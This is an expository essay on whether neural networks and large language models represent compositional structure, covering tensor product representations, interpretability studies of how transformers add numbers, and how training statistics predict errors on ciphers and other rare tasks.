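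Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have structured symbols if it implemented a classical machine. In that case, they said, connectionism would describe the hardware and leave the theory of thought unchanged. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

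The charge that networks lack structure implies that they will fail. The implementation option does not, because a network that implements a symbol system should be able to do whatever the symbol system can. Even the charge that networks lack structure doesn't imply that every network will fail. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that someone could build a network that happened to be systematic, by adding the matching unit every time, but they objected that nothing would guarantee this.

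Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the premise was wrong, because connectionists had made numerous attempts to represent structure in networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as answers to the challenge, and adds that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. One item on the list, a 1990 proposal by Paul Smolensky, has proved useful for studying language models.

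### How a list of numbers can record who did what

Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0), the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1), and a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words. "Cats chase dogs" then gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). "Dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1) + (1, 0), which is also (1, 1). Adding a vector for "chase" changes both totals by the same amount. The sum therefore records which animals are involved but not which one is chasing the other.

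Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position. It also arises in arithmetic and logic. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that loses order can't tell 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

Smolensky's solution is to give the positions vectors of their own. He calls the elements of a structure fillers and their positions roles, and combines them with an operation called the tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" be (0, 1). With the four products written in a row, the pairs come out as follows:

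- cats ⊗ subject = (1×1, 1×0, 0×1, 0×0) = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- dogs ⊗ object = (0×0, 0×1, 1×0, 1×1) = (0, 0, 0, 1)
- dogs ⊗ subject = (0×1, 0×0, 1×1, 1×0) = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- cats ⊗ object = (1×0, 1×1, 0×0, 0×1) = (0, 1, 0, 0)

"Cats chase dogs" is the sum of the first two, (1, 0, 0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" is the sum of the last two, (0, 1, 1, 0). The verb is left out because it has the same role in both sentences. The two orders have different codes, and the network can read the words back from them. To find the subject of (1, 0, 0, 1), it splits the code into the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiplies each pair by the subject vector number by number, and adds up the products. The first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0, which makes (1, 0), the vector for "cats".

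The version that McCoy and colleagues use has two more ingredients:

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each *f* is a filler and each *r* is its role. W is a grid of numbers that stretches and rotates the sum, and b shifts it. The resulting code looks like an arbitrary list of numbers, but the arrangement can survive in it, and a later part of the network can undo the stretching. So our inability to see grammar in a transformer's vectors is not evidence that they lack it.

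The tensor product also answers part of the 1988 objection. It builds "cats as subject" and "cats as object" from the same vector for "cats", so they are no longer unrelated units. With 80 nouns and two roles, a network needs 82 vectors to make all 160 combinations.

### Looking for symbols in trained networks

Smolensky had offered this as a way to design networks, though he also raised the possibility of networks learning such codes by themselves. He and three other researchers tested that idea in 2026. Their method, called DISCOVER, starts with a trained network and a guess about which roles it uses. The researchers adjust the fillers, the roles, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Then they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and let the rest of the network produce an answer. If the answer is still right, the formula has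 captured what the network needed to produce it.

They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, at least 99.98 percent of the answers stayed correct in each of the ten networks. When every letter had the same role, which ignores order, the formula did very badly.

The method apparently finds structure only when the network has kept it, although a formula with so many adjustable numbers might seem able to imitate anything. A version with 729 roles, which labelled each letter by its neighbours, did worse than the version with 21. And when the networks had to put letters in alphabetical order, so that the original order no longer mattered, the formula that ignored order did well.

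McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models with public weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector for the final full stop, the first point at which the model has read the whole sentence. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the network did this perfectly, whether it was given the model's own vector or one computed from the formula. For more varied sentences, a formula based on word positions worked better than one based on grammatical roles, so the full stop's vector seems to record word order more than grammatical structure.

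This showed that the information was present, but not that the language models used it. For that, the researchers took one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, and gave it problems from four domains:

- In arithmetic, it had to work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- In logic, it had to pick the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- In computer code, it had to predict the output of a short program.
- In language, it had to put a sentence into the passive or the present tense, or turn it into a question.

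They replaced the vectors for the varying part of each problem, at every token and in every layer, and kept the original vectors only for the fixed instructions. The best formula for the new vectors gave each token information about itself and all earlier tokens, labelled with roles such as "adjective describing the object". GPT-OSS did almost as well as before, and its largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

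### Moving an adjective from one noun to another

Because the code is a sum, one can change part of it by subtracting one term and adding another. Subtracting cats ⊗ subject from (1, 0, 0, 1), the code for "cats chase dogs", and adding dogs ⊗ subject gives (0, 0, 1, 1), the code for "dogs chase dogs".

McCoy and colleagues did the same to GPT-OSS's own vectors. When the model read a sentence such as "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted the part of the code for "clever" as a description of the subject and added the part for "clever" as a description of the object. GPT-OSS then behaved as though it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". When the task was to change the tense, moving an adjective worked 98 percent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8 percent of the time, even though a verb in the answer then had to change from singular to plural.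 The average over 31 kinds of edit in all four domains was 90.3 percent.

These edits are better evidence than the replacement test because they show that GPT-OSS responds to the separate parts of the code, and they give some idea of where those parts are. Editing the vectors at a word was nearly enough to swap it for another. To move a word to a new role, the researchers also had to edit the vectors of other tokens, so the structure is spread across the sentence. Edits that respected word order but not grammar mostly failed, so the code for "subject" in these tasks is not just a code for "near the beginning", regardless of what the full stops contain.

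A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that "clever, describing the subject" might be a single memorised item. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it on sentences with "scientist" in other positions but never as the subject, then test whether it produced the right vectors for sentences with a scientist as subject. If the network stored each pair as a separate item, the formula could match the leftover words to the empty positions only by chance. With three missing pairs there are six possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. The formula did much better than chance for almost every network, and for GPT-OSS in every task except arithmetic.

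However, the pairs were new only to the formula, since the network had already been trained on them. Networks have often done poorly when tested on new combinations. In experiments by Kim and Linzen in 2020, networks trained on sentences that used "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object, which is the kind of gap the 1988 argument predicts. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for combinations in its training data. If so, a model trained on much of the internet would seldom show this weakness, because its training data contains most common words in most positions.

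The method has other limits. The researchers supply the roles, so the formula doesn't have to do the grammatical analysis that GPT-OSS did. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather but not how feathers grow. A simple program could do all the tasks perfectly, which isn't true of most uses of language. The formula also treats each role as a single unit, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally needs roles that are themselves combinations, such as "object of the hating". The mathematics allows for those, but the experiments didn't test them.

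### The same sentences in the brain

The brain is a neural network too, and McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility that it uses similar codes. They had no brain data. A study that did, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning*, suggests that people and several transformers organise sentences differently. (Its first author is James Fodor, not the Jerry Fodor of 1988.)

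The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. The sentences in a group share most of their words, and some differ mainly in who does what. One group includes "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner, most of them seeing each one four times. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was and how similar the two vectors were in each model. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by similarity gives the same order for the model and the brain, 0 that the two rankings are unrelated, and a negative number that they tend to be opposite.

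Every approach had a positive correlation across all 5,778 pairs, because sentences about different things are easy to tell apart by their words. The informative pairs are the 918 within the groups. The table gives the correlations for those pairs, both in brain areas that process language and with similarity ratings that the researchers collected online from other people.

| How the sentences were represented | Brain activity | People's ratings |
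|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The transformers did better than the approach that ignores order, but they treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The approach with a separate vector for each role did best, as the researchers had predicted.

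Fodor and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles, such as who brought whom. In the winning approach, GPT-4, itself a transformer, worked out the role of each word. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how similar two sentences were, its answers had a correlation of 0.838 with people's ratings on the difficult pairs, higher than anything in the table. They conclude that a system can use language as people do but represent it differently.

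Even that conclusion needs some caution. The five transformers were mostly small or old, and the newest, Llama 3, was the version with 8 billion parameters. The correlations with brain activity are tiny. More worryingly, people's ratings barely correlated with brain activity on the difficult pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Still, if human judgements of meaning don't match the scans either, a model's poor match is hard to interpret as a fault in its grasp of meaning.

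The brain study and DISCOVER measure different things, so their findings about how transformers represent roles are compatible. In the earlier example, "subject" could stay (1, 0) while "object" changes to (0.8, 0.6), which points in a fairly similar direction. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes (1, 0, 0.8, 0.6) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0.8, 0.6, 1, 0). On the usual scale for comparing vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common, the two sentences score 0.8, up from 0 in the earlier example. The codes are still different, and a network can recover exactly who chases whom. A transformer could therefore store roles reliably and also place the two sentences close together, as the models in the brain study did.

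### What is left of the dilemma

The 1988 argument has done poorly as a forecast of ability. GPT-OSS consists of vectors and connections, and nobody gave it symbols for "subject" and "object", yet it succeeds 94 percent of the time at turning an active sentence into a passive one. A defender can reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing networks whose representations have no parts, and that GPT-OSS has turned out not to be one of them. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it means that one can't predict a network's abilities from its design alone, because whether its representations have parts depends on what it learns.

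The evidence better supports the implementation option. Fodor and Pylyshyn required that representations have parts and that processes respond to those parts, and the edits to GPT-OSS are good evidence that the model meets both requirements. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless do not say that the model implements a symbol system. They favour Smolensky's limitivism, the view that networks come close to being symbol systems but never quite are.

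One of their reasons is that about a tenth of the edits fail. This is weak evidence, because a slightly wrong formula would cause failures even in a perfectly symbolic network. The full stops provide stronger evidence. The separate network reconstructed 71 percent of the complicated sentences word for word from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors and 96 percent from the formula's vectors, although it had trained only on the real ones. The most likely explanation is that the real vectors follow the formula with some noise, and the formula removes the noise. McCoy and colleagues think some of these departures from the formula may be useful, for instance in handling the parts of language that don't follow neat rules.

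GPT-OSS is also not a "mere" implementation in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, where the network is a detail of the hardware. They insisted that a theory must explain why minds are always systematic, and thought that only a classical architecture could do that. For GPT-OSS, an explanation of systematicity has to include training. McCoy and colleagues note that training may produce systematicity only because the text comes from people, who are already systematic, and because there is far more of it than any child hears. The result therefore leaves open how people become systematic, but it shows that a network can acquire much of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought essential, without anyone building it in.

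## Addition by an unfamiliar method

GPT-OSS tracks subjects and objects in a way a grammarian would recognise, but addition at first looks like the opposite case. Researchers have looked inside several transformers that can add, and most of the methods they found look nothing like the one children learn at school.

To add 36 and 59 on paper, most people start with the right-hand column. 6 + 9 is 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, and the answer is 95. The method requires only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, yet it works for numbers of any length. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks the method down into adding a pair of digits, making a carry and using it. The paper counts ten billion different problems with two five-digit numbers, which is more than anyone could memorize. A system that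 adds in some other way may be equally general, or it may use a set of tricks that happen to cover the usual cases.

### A small network that adds angles

The best-understood example comes from modular addition, in which numbers start again at 0 when they reach a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 is 2 more than 12. The limit is called the modulus, written *p* here.

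In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by *p* = 113. Each number was a single token without digits, so the network could not add column by column, and nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

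The trained network represents numbers as angles. On a smaller dial with *p* = 7, for example, 5 is five sevenths of a full turn and 4 is four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, and because a full turn brings the hand back to its start, the hand ends at two sevenths. This matches the correct answer, 2, which is the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of the hand. Two rules from school trigonometry then add angles using only multiplication, addition and subtraction:

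cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 5 and 4 on the dial of seven, the cosines are about −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are about −0.97 and −0.43. The first rule gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of two sevenths of a turn.

The network still has to get from an angle to an answer. It does this by giving every candidate *c* a score:

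score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when *c* is the right answer. Each *k* is a frequency. With *k* = 2, every number turns the hand twice as far as it does with *k* = 1. For *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *p* = 7, the two frequencies give these scores:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Total |
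|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.62, a gap of only 0.38. The second frequency widens the gap because it places those neighbours further from the right answer on the dial. This matters much more for 113 numbers, where the closest wrong answer on any single dial scores 0.998. The network learned to use five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own weight in the total.

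### How the researchers checked the circuit

The waves inside the network could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network's answers depended on the waves. They fitted the formula to the network's scores, and it accounted for 95 percent of the variation. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) fell to about a fifth of its previous value.

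The researchers also removed parts of the scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When they blocked the ten directions in the network's activity that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. These tests are strong evidence that the circuit produces the answers and that the network has no other good method available.

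Early in training, the network did almost perfectly on the pairs it had seen and badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. The circuit for addition then formed gradually, between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training data. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit, and it ended near 100 percent.

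Training penalised large connection strengths, which favoured the circuit because it needs less total strength than the memorised answers do. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to using the circuit. So the same architecture and examples can produce either a lookup table or a general method, depending on how training goes.

### How a large model adds 36 and 59

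A network trained only on modular addition might be a special case. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's general-purpose language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the model that respond to a recognisable property of the input, and followed how these features affect one another.

The model works along two paths at once. On one, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

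No step in this account carries a 1. The rough path replaces the carry, because its estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, which also ends in 5. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than five. The other path is more familiar because it amounts to a memorised table of single-digit sums, which people also use.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths. The model's explanation describes how people add on paper but is wrong about what happened inside the model. The researchers suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that gives it no insight into its own method.

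A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence that it uses the school method. The false explanation is also not evidence against its ability to add, because adding and describing how one adds are different skills.

A written chain of thought differs because later passes can read a carry that the model has written down. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies passages in which a reasoning model works out a carry and then uses it. According to the paper, however, models often describe their problem-solving inaccurately even in such passages, and no earlier work was known to have established a conventional algorithm inside a reasoning model.

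The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text where nothing indicated that there was anything to add. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had thus learned a piece of arithmetic that it could also use in a reference list.

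### A helix or a bag of rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the dials of the small network in three mid-sized language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models place each number on several circles at once. On the circle with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position because they have the same last digit. The circle with a period of 2 separates odd from even, and other circles have periods of 5 and 100. The models also place each number along a straight line according to its overall size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix, the shape a circle makes when it is drawn out along a line.

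In GPT-J, the model copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token, the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's own activity with a computed helix, which restored most of the correct answer's advantage. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, though they suspect it uses the trigonometric rules above.

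GPT-J's line is slightly imprecise, so the line alone is not enough for reliable addition. In a preliminary test with answers below 100, adding positions along the line gave the right result less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. The circles seem to protect against small errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to people's use of decimal digits, which also repeat in cycles, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. They see digits as an improvement on the slide rule, on which people add by lining up lengths.

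Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), and reached the less favourable conclusion that these neurons follow narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, such as whether a number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they give 158 the highest score.

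Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's behaviour on arithmetic problems, and they could match 91 percent of these neurons to a rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy more on the problems it covers than on others. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a store of memorised answers.

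Newer work suggests that the two descriptions partly overlap. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does not use the small network's method with *p* = 12, even though earlier research had shown that it arranges the months in a circle. When the researchers moved the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they moved activity the other way, it tended to answer 14.

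Just 28 neurons in one layer perform much of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off cut accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86 percent.

The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where much of the team works, uses 6 + 8 as an example. On the circle of 5, 6 and 8 count as 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On the circle of 10 their sum, 14, counts as 4, and on the circle of 2 it counts as 0. The small circles help the model tell apart neighbouring numbers, which lie close together on the circle of 100. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for odd and even sums, probability shifted from the right answers to their neighbours.

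A neuron that responds to odd sums implements a narrow rule of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues described, but it is also part of a method that many neurons carry out together to work out the sum. So "heuristics" and "algorithm" may sometimes describe the same neurons at different levels of detail.

That doesn't settle the whole dispute. The helix explains Llama's behaviour less well than GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may also use other methods. Feucht and colleagues could change Llama's answers by adjusting the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire calls the resulting account compelling but incomplete.

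Whether models carry is also an open question. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* argues that because the carry is essential to addition, circuits without one may be incidental to how the models add. The rough path in Claude shows one way to add small numbers without an explicit carry. With longer numbers, information has to pass from one column to the next. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several longer numbers and found that a model's internal states form a cluster for each answer digit, subdivided by the incoming carry. This shows that the states contain information about the carry, but not that the model uses it.

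### The same mistake for a different reason

GPT-J got 19.5 percent of sums with numbers up to 99 wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was exactly ten too low 46 percent of the time and exactly ten too high 28 percent of the time. A teacher whose pupil wrote 85 for 36 + 59 would suspect a forgotten carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected the same of GPT-J, so they checked whether the answers that were ten too low came mainly from problems whose last digits add up to ten or more, as they should if the model were failing to carry. They found no significant tendency of that kind.

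The problem seems to arise later, when the model turns the helix into an answer. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 share a position on the circle of 10, so all three get high scores. The model also tends to favour smaller numbers, which explains why its wrong answers are more often too low than too high. GPT-J neither adds in columns nor drops a carry, though these errors could suggest that it does both.

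### The charge of mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf would call it mechanistic chauvinism to conclude that a model can't really add because it adds with circles. A critic who concludes this treats an unfamiliar method as a narrow one, however well the model adds. Millière and Rathkopf sum up this attitude as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

They propose testing instead whether the method is robust and carries over to new cases. A giant table of memorised sums fails this test because it is useless for any sum it doesn't contain, while a general algorithm passes even if no person has ever used it.

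One objection is that people are the only proper standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf answer that people are only a first template. The objection is weak for addition anyway, because success means getting the correct sum, and 36 + 59 is 95 whoever adds it up. The objection would have more force for a task such as comforting a friend, where people's reactions partly define what counts as success.

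Millière and Rathkopf warn their own side that researchers can find a neat circuit in a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does. The small network's circuit meets this concern better than any of the findings about large models, because removing the circuit destroyed the ability and removing everything else left it intact.

### Does the method carry over to new numbers?

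The small network failed the test of generality while it relied on memorised answers and passed once it used the circuit instead. The circuit's method is the least human of those described here, so in this case an unfamiliar method was no reason to expect a narrow ability.

The circuit generalizes only within the range of numbers it was trained on. All the new pairs used the same 113 numbers as the training pairs, and the network has no token for 113 or anything larger, so it cannot take larger numbers as input. Extending the range would take more training, whereas a pupil who has learned to add two-digit numbers in columns can add six-digit numbers with the same procedure.

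The large models do less well, even within the range researchers examined most closely. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent, and all three had more trouble when the numbers were large. These scores are far better than a table of sums from the training text would be likely to achieve on unfamiliar pairs, but worse than one would expect from a fully reliable algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had plenty of relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but together they gave the right answer too little support. GPT-J's internal representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so its method for two digits may not extend smoothly to three.

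*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on addition and found that all of them did poorly as the numbers grew longer, though the decline was not always steady. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 percent of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of those made by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, the model misaligns the numbers and adds digits from different columns. In the second, it carries when the digits in a column add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10.

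Mistakes in carrying mostly fit a simple formula. They occur at borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. If a model has a probability *q* of getting each of these columns wrong, its chance of getting all *n* of them right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. In random numbers, about one column in five is borderline. With a 1 percent error rate on these columns, a model would get all of them right 83 percent of the time in a typical sum of two 100-digit numbers, but only 15 percent of the time with 1,000-digit numbers.

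Language models add less accurately as the numbers get longer, which limits what they can do unaided but is weak evidence that they lack a general method. A person who added in columns and made slips at the same rate would show the same decline, and nobody would conclude that this person didn't know how to add. The gradual decline suggests a procedure that applies to every column and sometimes goes wrong. If the models relied on a table of memorised sums, their accuracy would fall much more abruptly once the numbers got too long for the table.

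Errors with shifted numbers have a less human cause. They often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, and *AI-rithmetic* suggests that multi-digit tokens may explain this. If a model reads digits in groups of three from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 987654 becomes 987 and 654. The first groups then have different place values, and the model has to line them up before it can add. A person who writes one number under the other can see whether the columns match.

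Tokenization also limits how far the other findings extend, and transformers probably do not all add in the same way. Nikankin and colleagues point out that their models read numbers of several digits as single tokens, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might work quite differently. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* describes a small transformer for five-digit addition in terms of digit sums and carries, and reports that it learned each digit of the answer independently.

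### Where an unfamiliar method fails

The best reply to Millière and Rathkopf accepts their criterion but denies that good scores can show that a model meets it. Any set of test problems covers only a tiny share of the possible sums. Teachers know from long experience where people's methods of addition go wrong and which problems reveal the errors. We lack that experience with an unfamiliar method, so it may fail on problems nobody thought to test.

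In 55,555 + 44,445, for example, the last column produces a carry that passes through all the others, because each of them adds up to 9. Fewer than one in 20,000 random five-digit problems have a carry that travels this far. A model could get all of them wrong, and more than 90% of the time a test of a thousand random problems would not include any. This worry is realistic, since *Understanding Addition in Transformers* identified a rare kind of problem on which a small transformer was unsafe to use, and explained why, by working out the model's algorithm.

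Knowing the method a large model uses can help explain and predict errors in a way that its score alone cannot, as Llama's trouble with months shows. For offsets of up to a year, Llama answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. Feucht and colleagues took the internal activity from month questions that the model had got wrong and moved it into an ordinary sum, and the model then gave the correct total 63 percent of the time. So it had often added correctly but gone wrong in turning the total into a month, which more practice at addition would not fix. Someone who knew the method could have guessed that "two months after December" would be harder than "two months after March".

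This reply is sound, and it gives a good reason to study how models work before relying on them. But it doesn't show that an unfamiliar method gives only a narrow ability, since school addition also has weak points. An unfamiliar method justifies more testing, especially of rare cases, to find out how far it generalises. The circuits described here range from handling nearly every possible pair of 113 numbers to handling four out of five two-digit sums.

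## Ciphers and letter counting: predicting errors from training and input

Researchers had to look inside Llama to learn why it makes mistakes when counting months past December. It would be more convenient to predict where a model will make errors before testing it, using a known difference between models and people. Such predictions have worked best so far for decoding simple ciphers and counting the letters in a word.

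### From the training problem to the errors

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ask what problem a language model had to solve during training and what quirks a good solution would have. They borrow this approach from biology. Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference.

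For the models of 2023, the problem was mostly to predict the next word of Internet text, which researchers call autoregression. A neural network learns statistics, and in this case they are the statistics of word sequences on the Internet. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions, which should hold even when a task has exactly one right answer:

- Models do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complicated, because they have seen more examples.
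- Models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
- Models sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this matters less.

All three are comparisons. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they predict which of two things is harder for a model, not what a model cannot do.

### Decoding a message by hand

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode *f*, the 6th letter, one counts back 13 places to −7, then adds 26 to return to the alphabet, which gives 19, or *s*. The *g* (7) becomes 20, or *t*, the *n* (14) becomes 1, or *a*, and the *l* (12) becomes 25, or *y*. The small network that added angles did the same kind of modular arithmetic, with 113 in place of 26.

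With a shift of 2, "stay" becomes "uvca". Decoding it works the same way as decoding a larger shift but takes less counting, so someone who can decode one shift ought to be able to decode them all.

On the Internet, however, some shifts are far more common than others. People in online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so explanations of ciphers often do too, and a shift of 1 is the simplest illustration. Other shifts are rare. McCoy and colleagues estimate that rot-13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

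### Why a likely answer has an advantage

It isn't obvious why the probability of a sentence should matter to a cipher, since the coded text fixes the answer completely. The argument uses Bayes' rule, which for this case says:

P(answer | input) = P(input | answer) × P(answer) / P(input)

P(input | answer) measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text. P(answer) is how likely the candidate is as a piece of writing, without considering the coded text. P(input) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable.

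One of the test sentences was "Well, if they don't code, so be it", where most writers would have put "come". In rot-13, "code" is *pbqr* and "come" is *pbzr*. A perfect decoder knows that "come" never produces *pbqr*, so "come" gets a fit of 0 and loses, however natural it sounds. Now take an imperfect decoder, with numbers invented for illustration. It gives *pbqr* a probability of 0.9 if the word is "code" and 0.02 if the word is "come". From the rest of the sentence, it gives "come" a probability of 0.2 and "code" only 0.001. The products are:

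- code: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- come: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004

The wrong word comes out more than four times as likely, although the decoder was nearly right about the letters. If better decoding changes the two fits to 0.99 and 0.001, the products become 0.00099 and 0.0002, making "code" about five times as likely. So the bias towards likely answers should shrink as a model gets better at a task, but some bias should remain as long as there is any doubt.

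McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model carries out this calculation. In Marr's terms, they describe the problem without specifying the procedure.

### What GPT-4 did

The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely version of each by swapping in odd words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a very unlikely one by shuffling the words of that version. GPT-4 had to decode the sentences from rot-13 without writing out any steps. It got 51 percent of the likely sentences right and 13 percent of the very unlikely ones.

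The table shows some of GPT-4's results, in percent correct. In the first four rows, only the probability of the answer changes, while in the last four, the task changes from a common version to a rare one.

| Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97 | 53 |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
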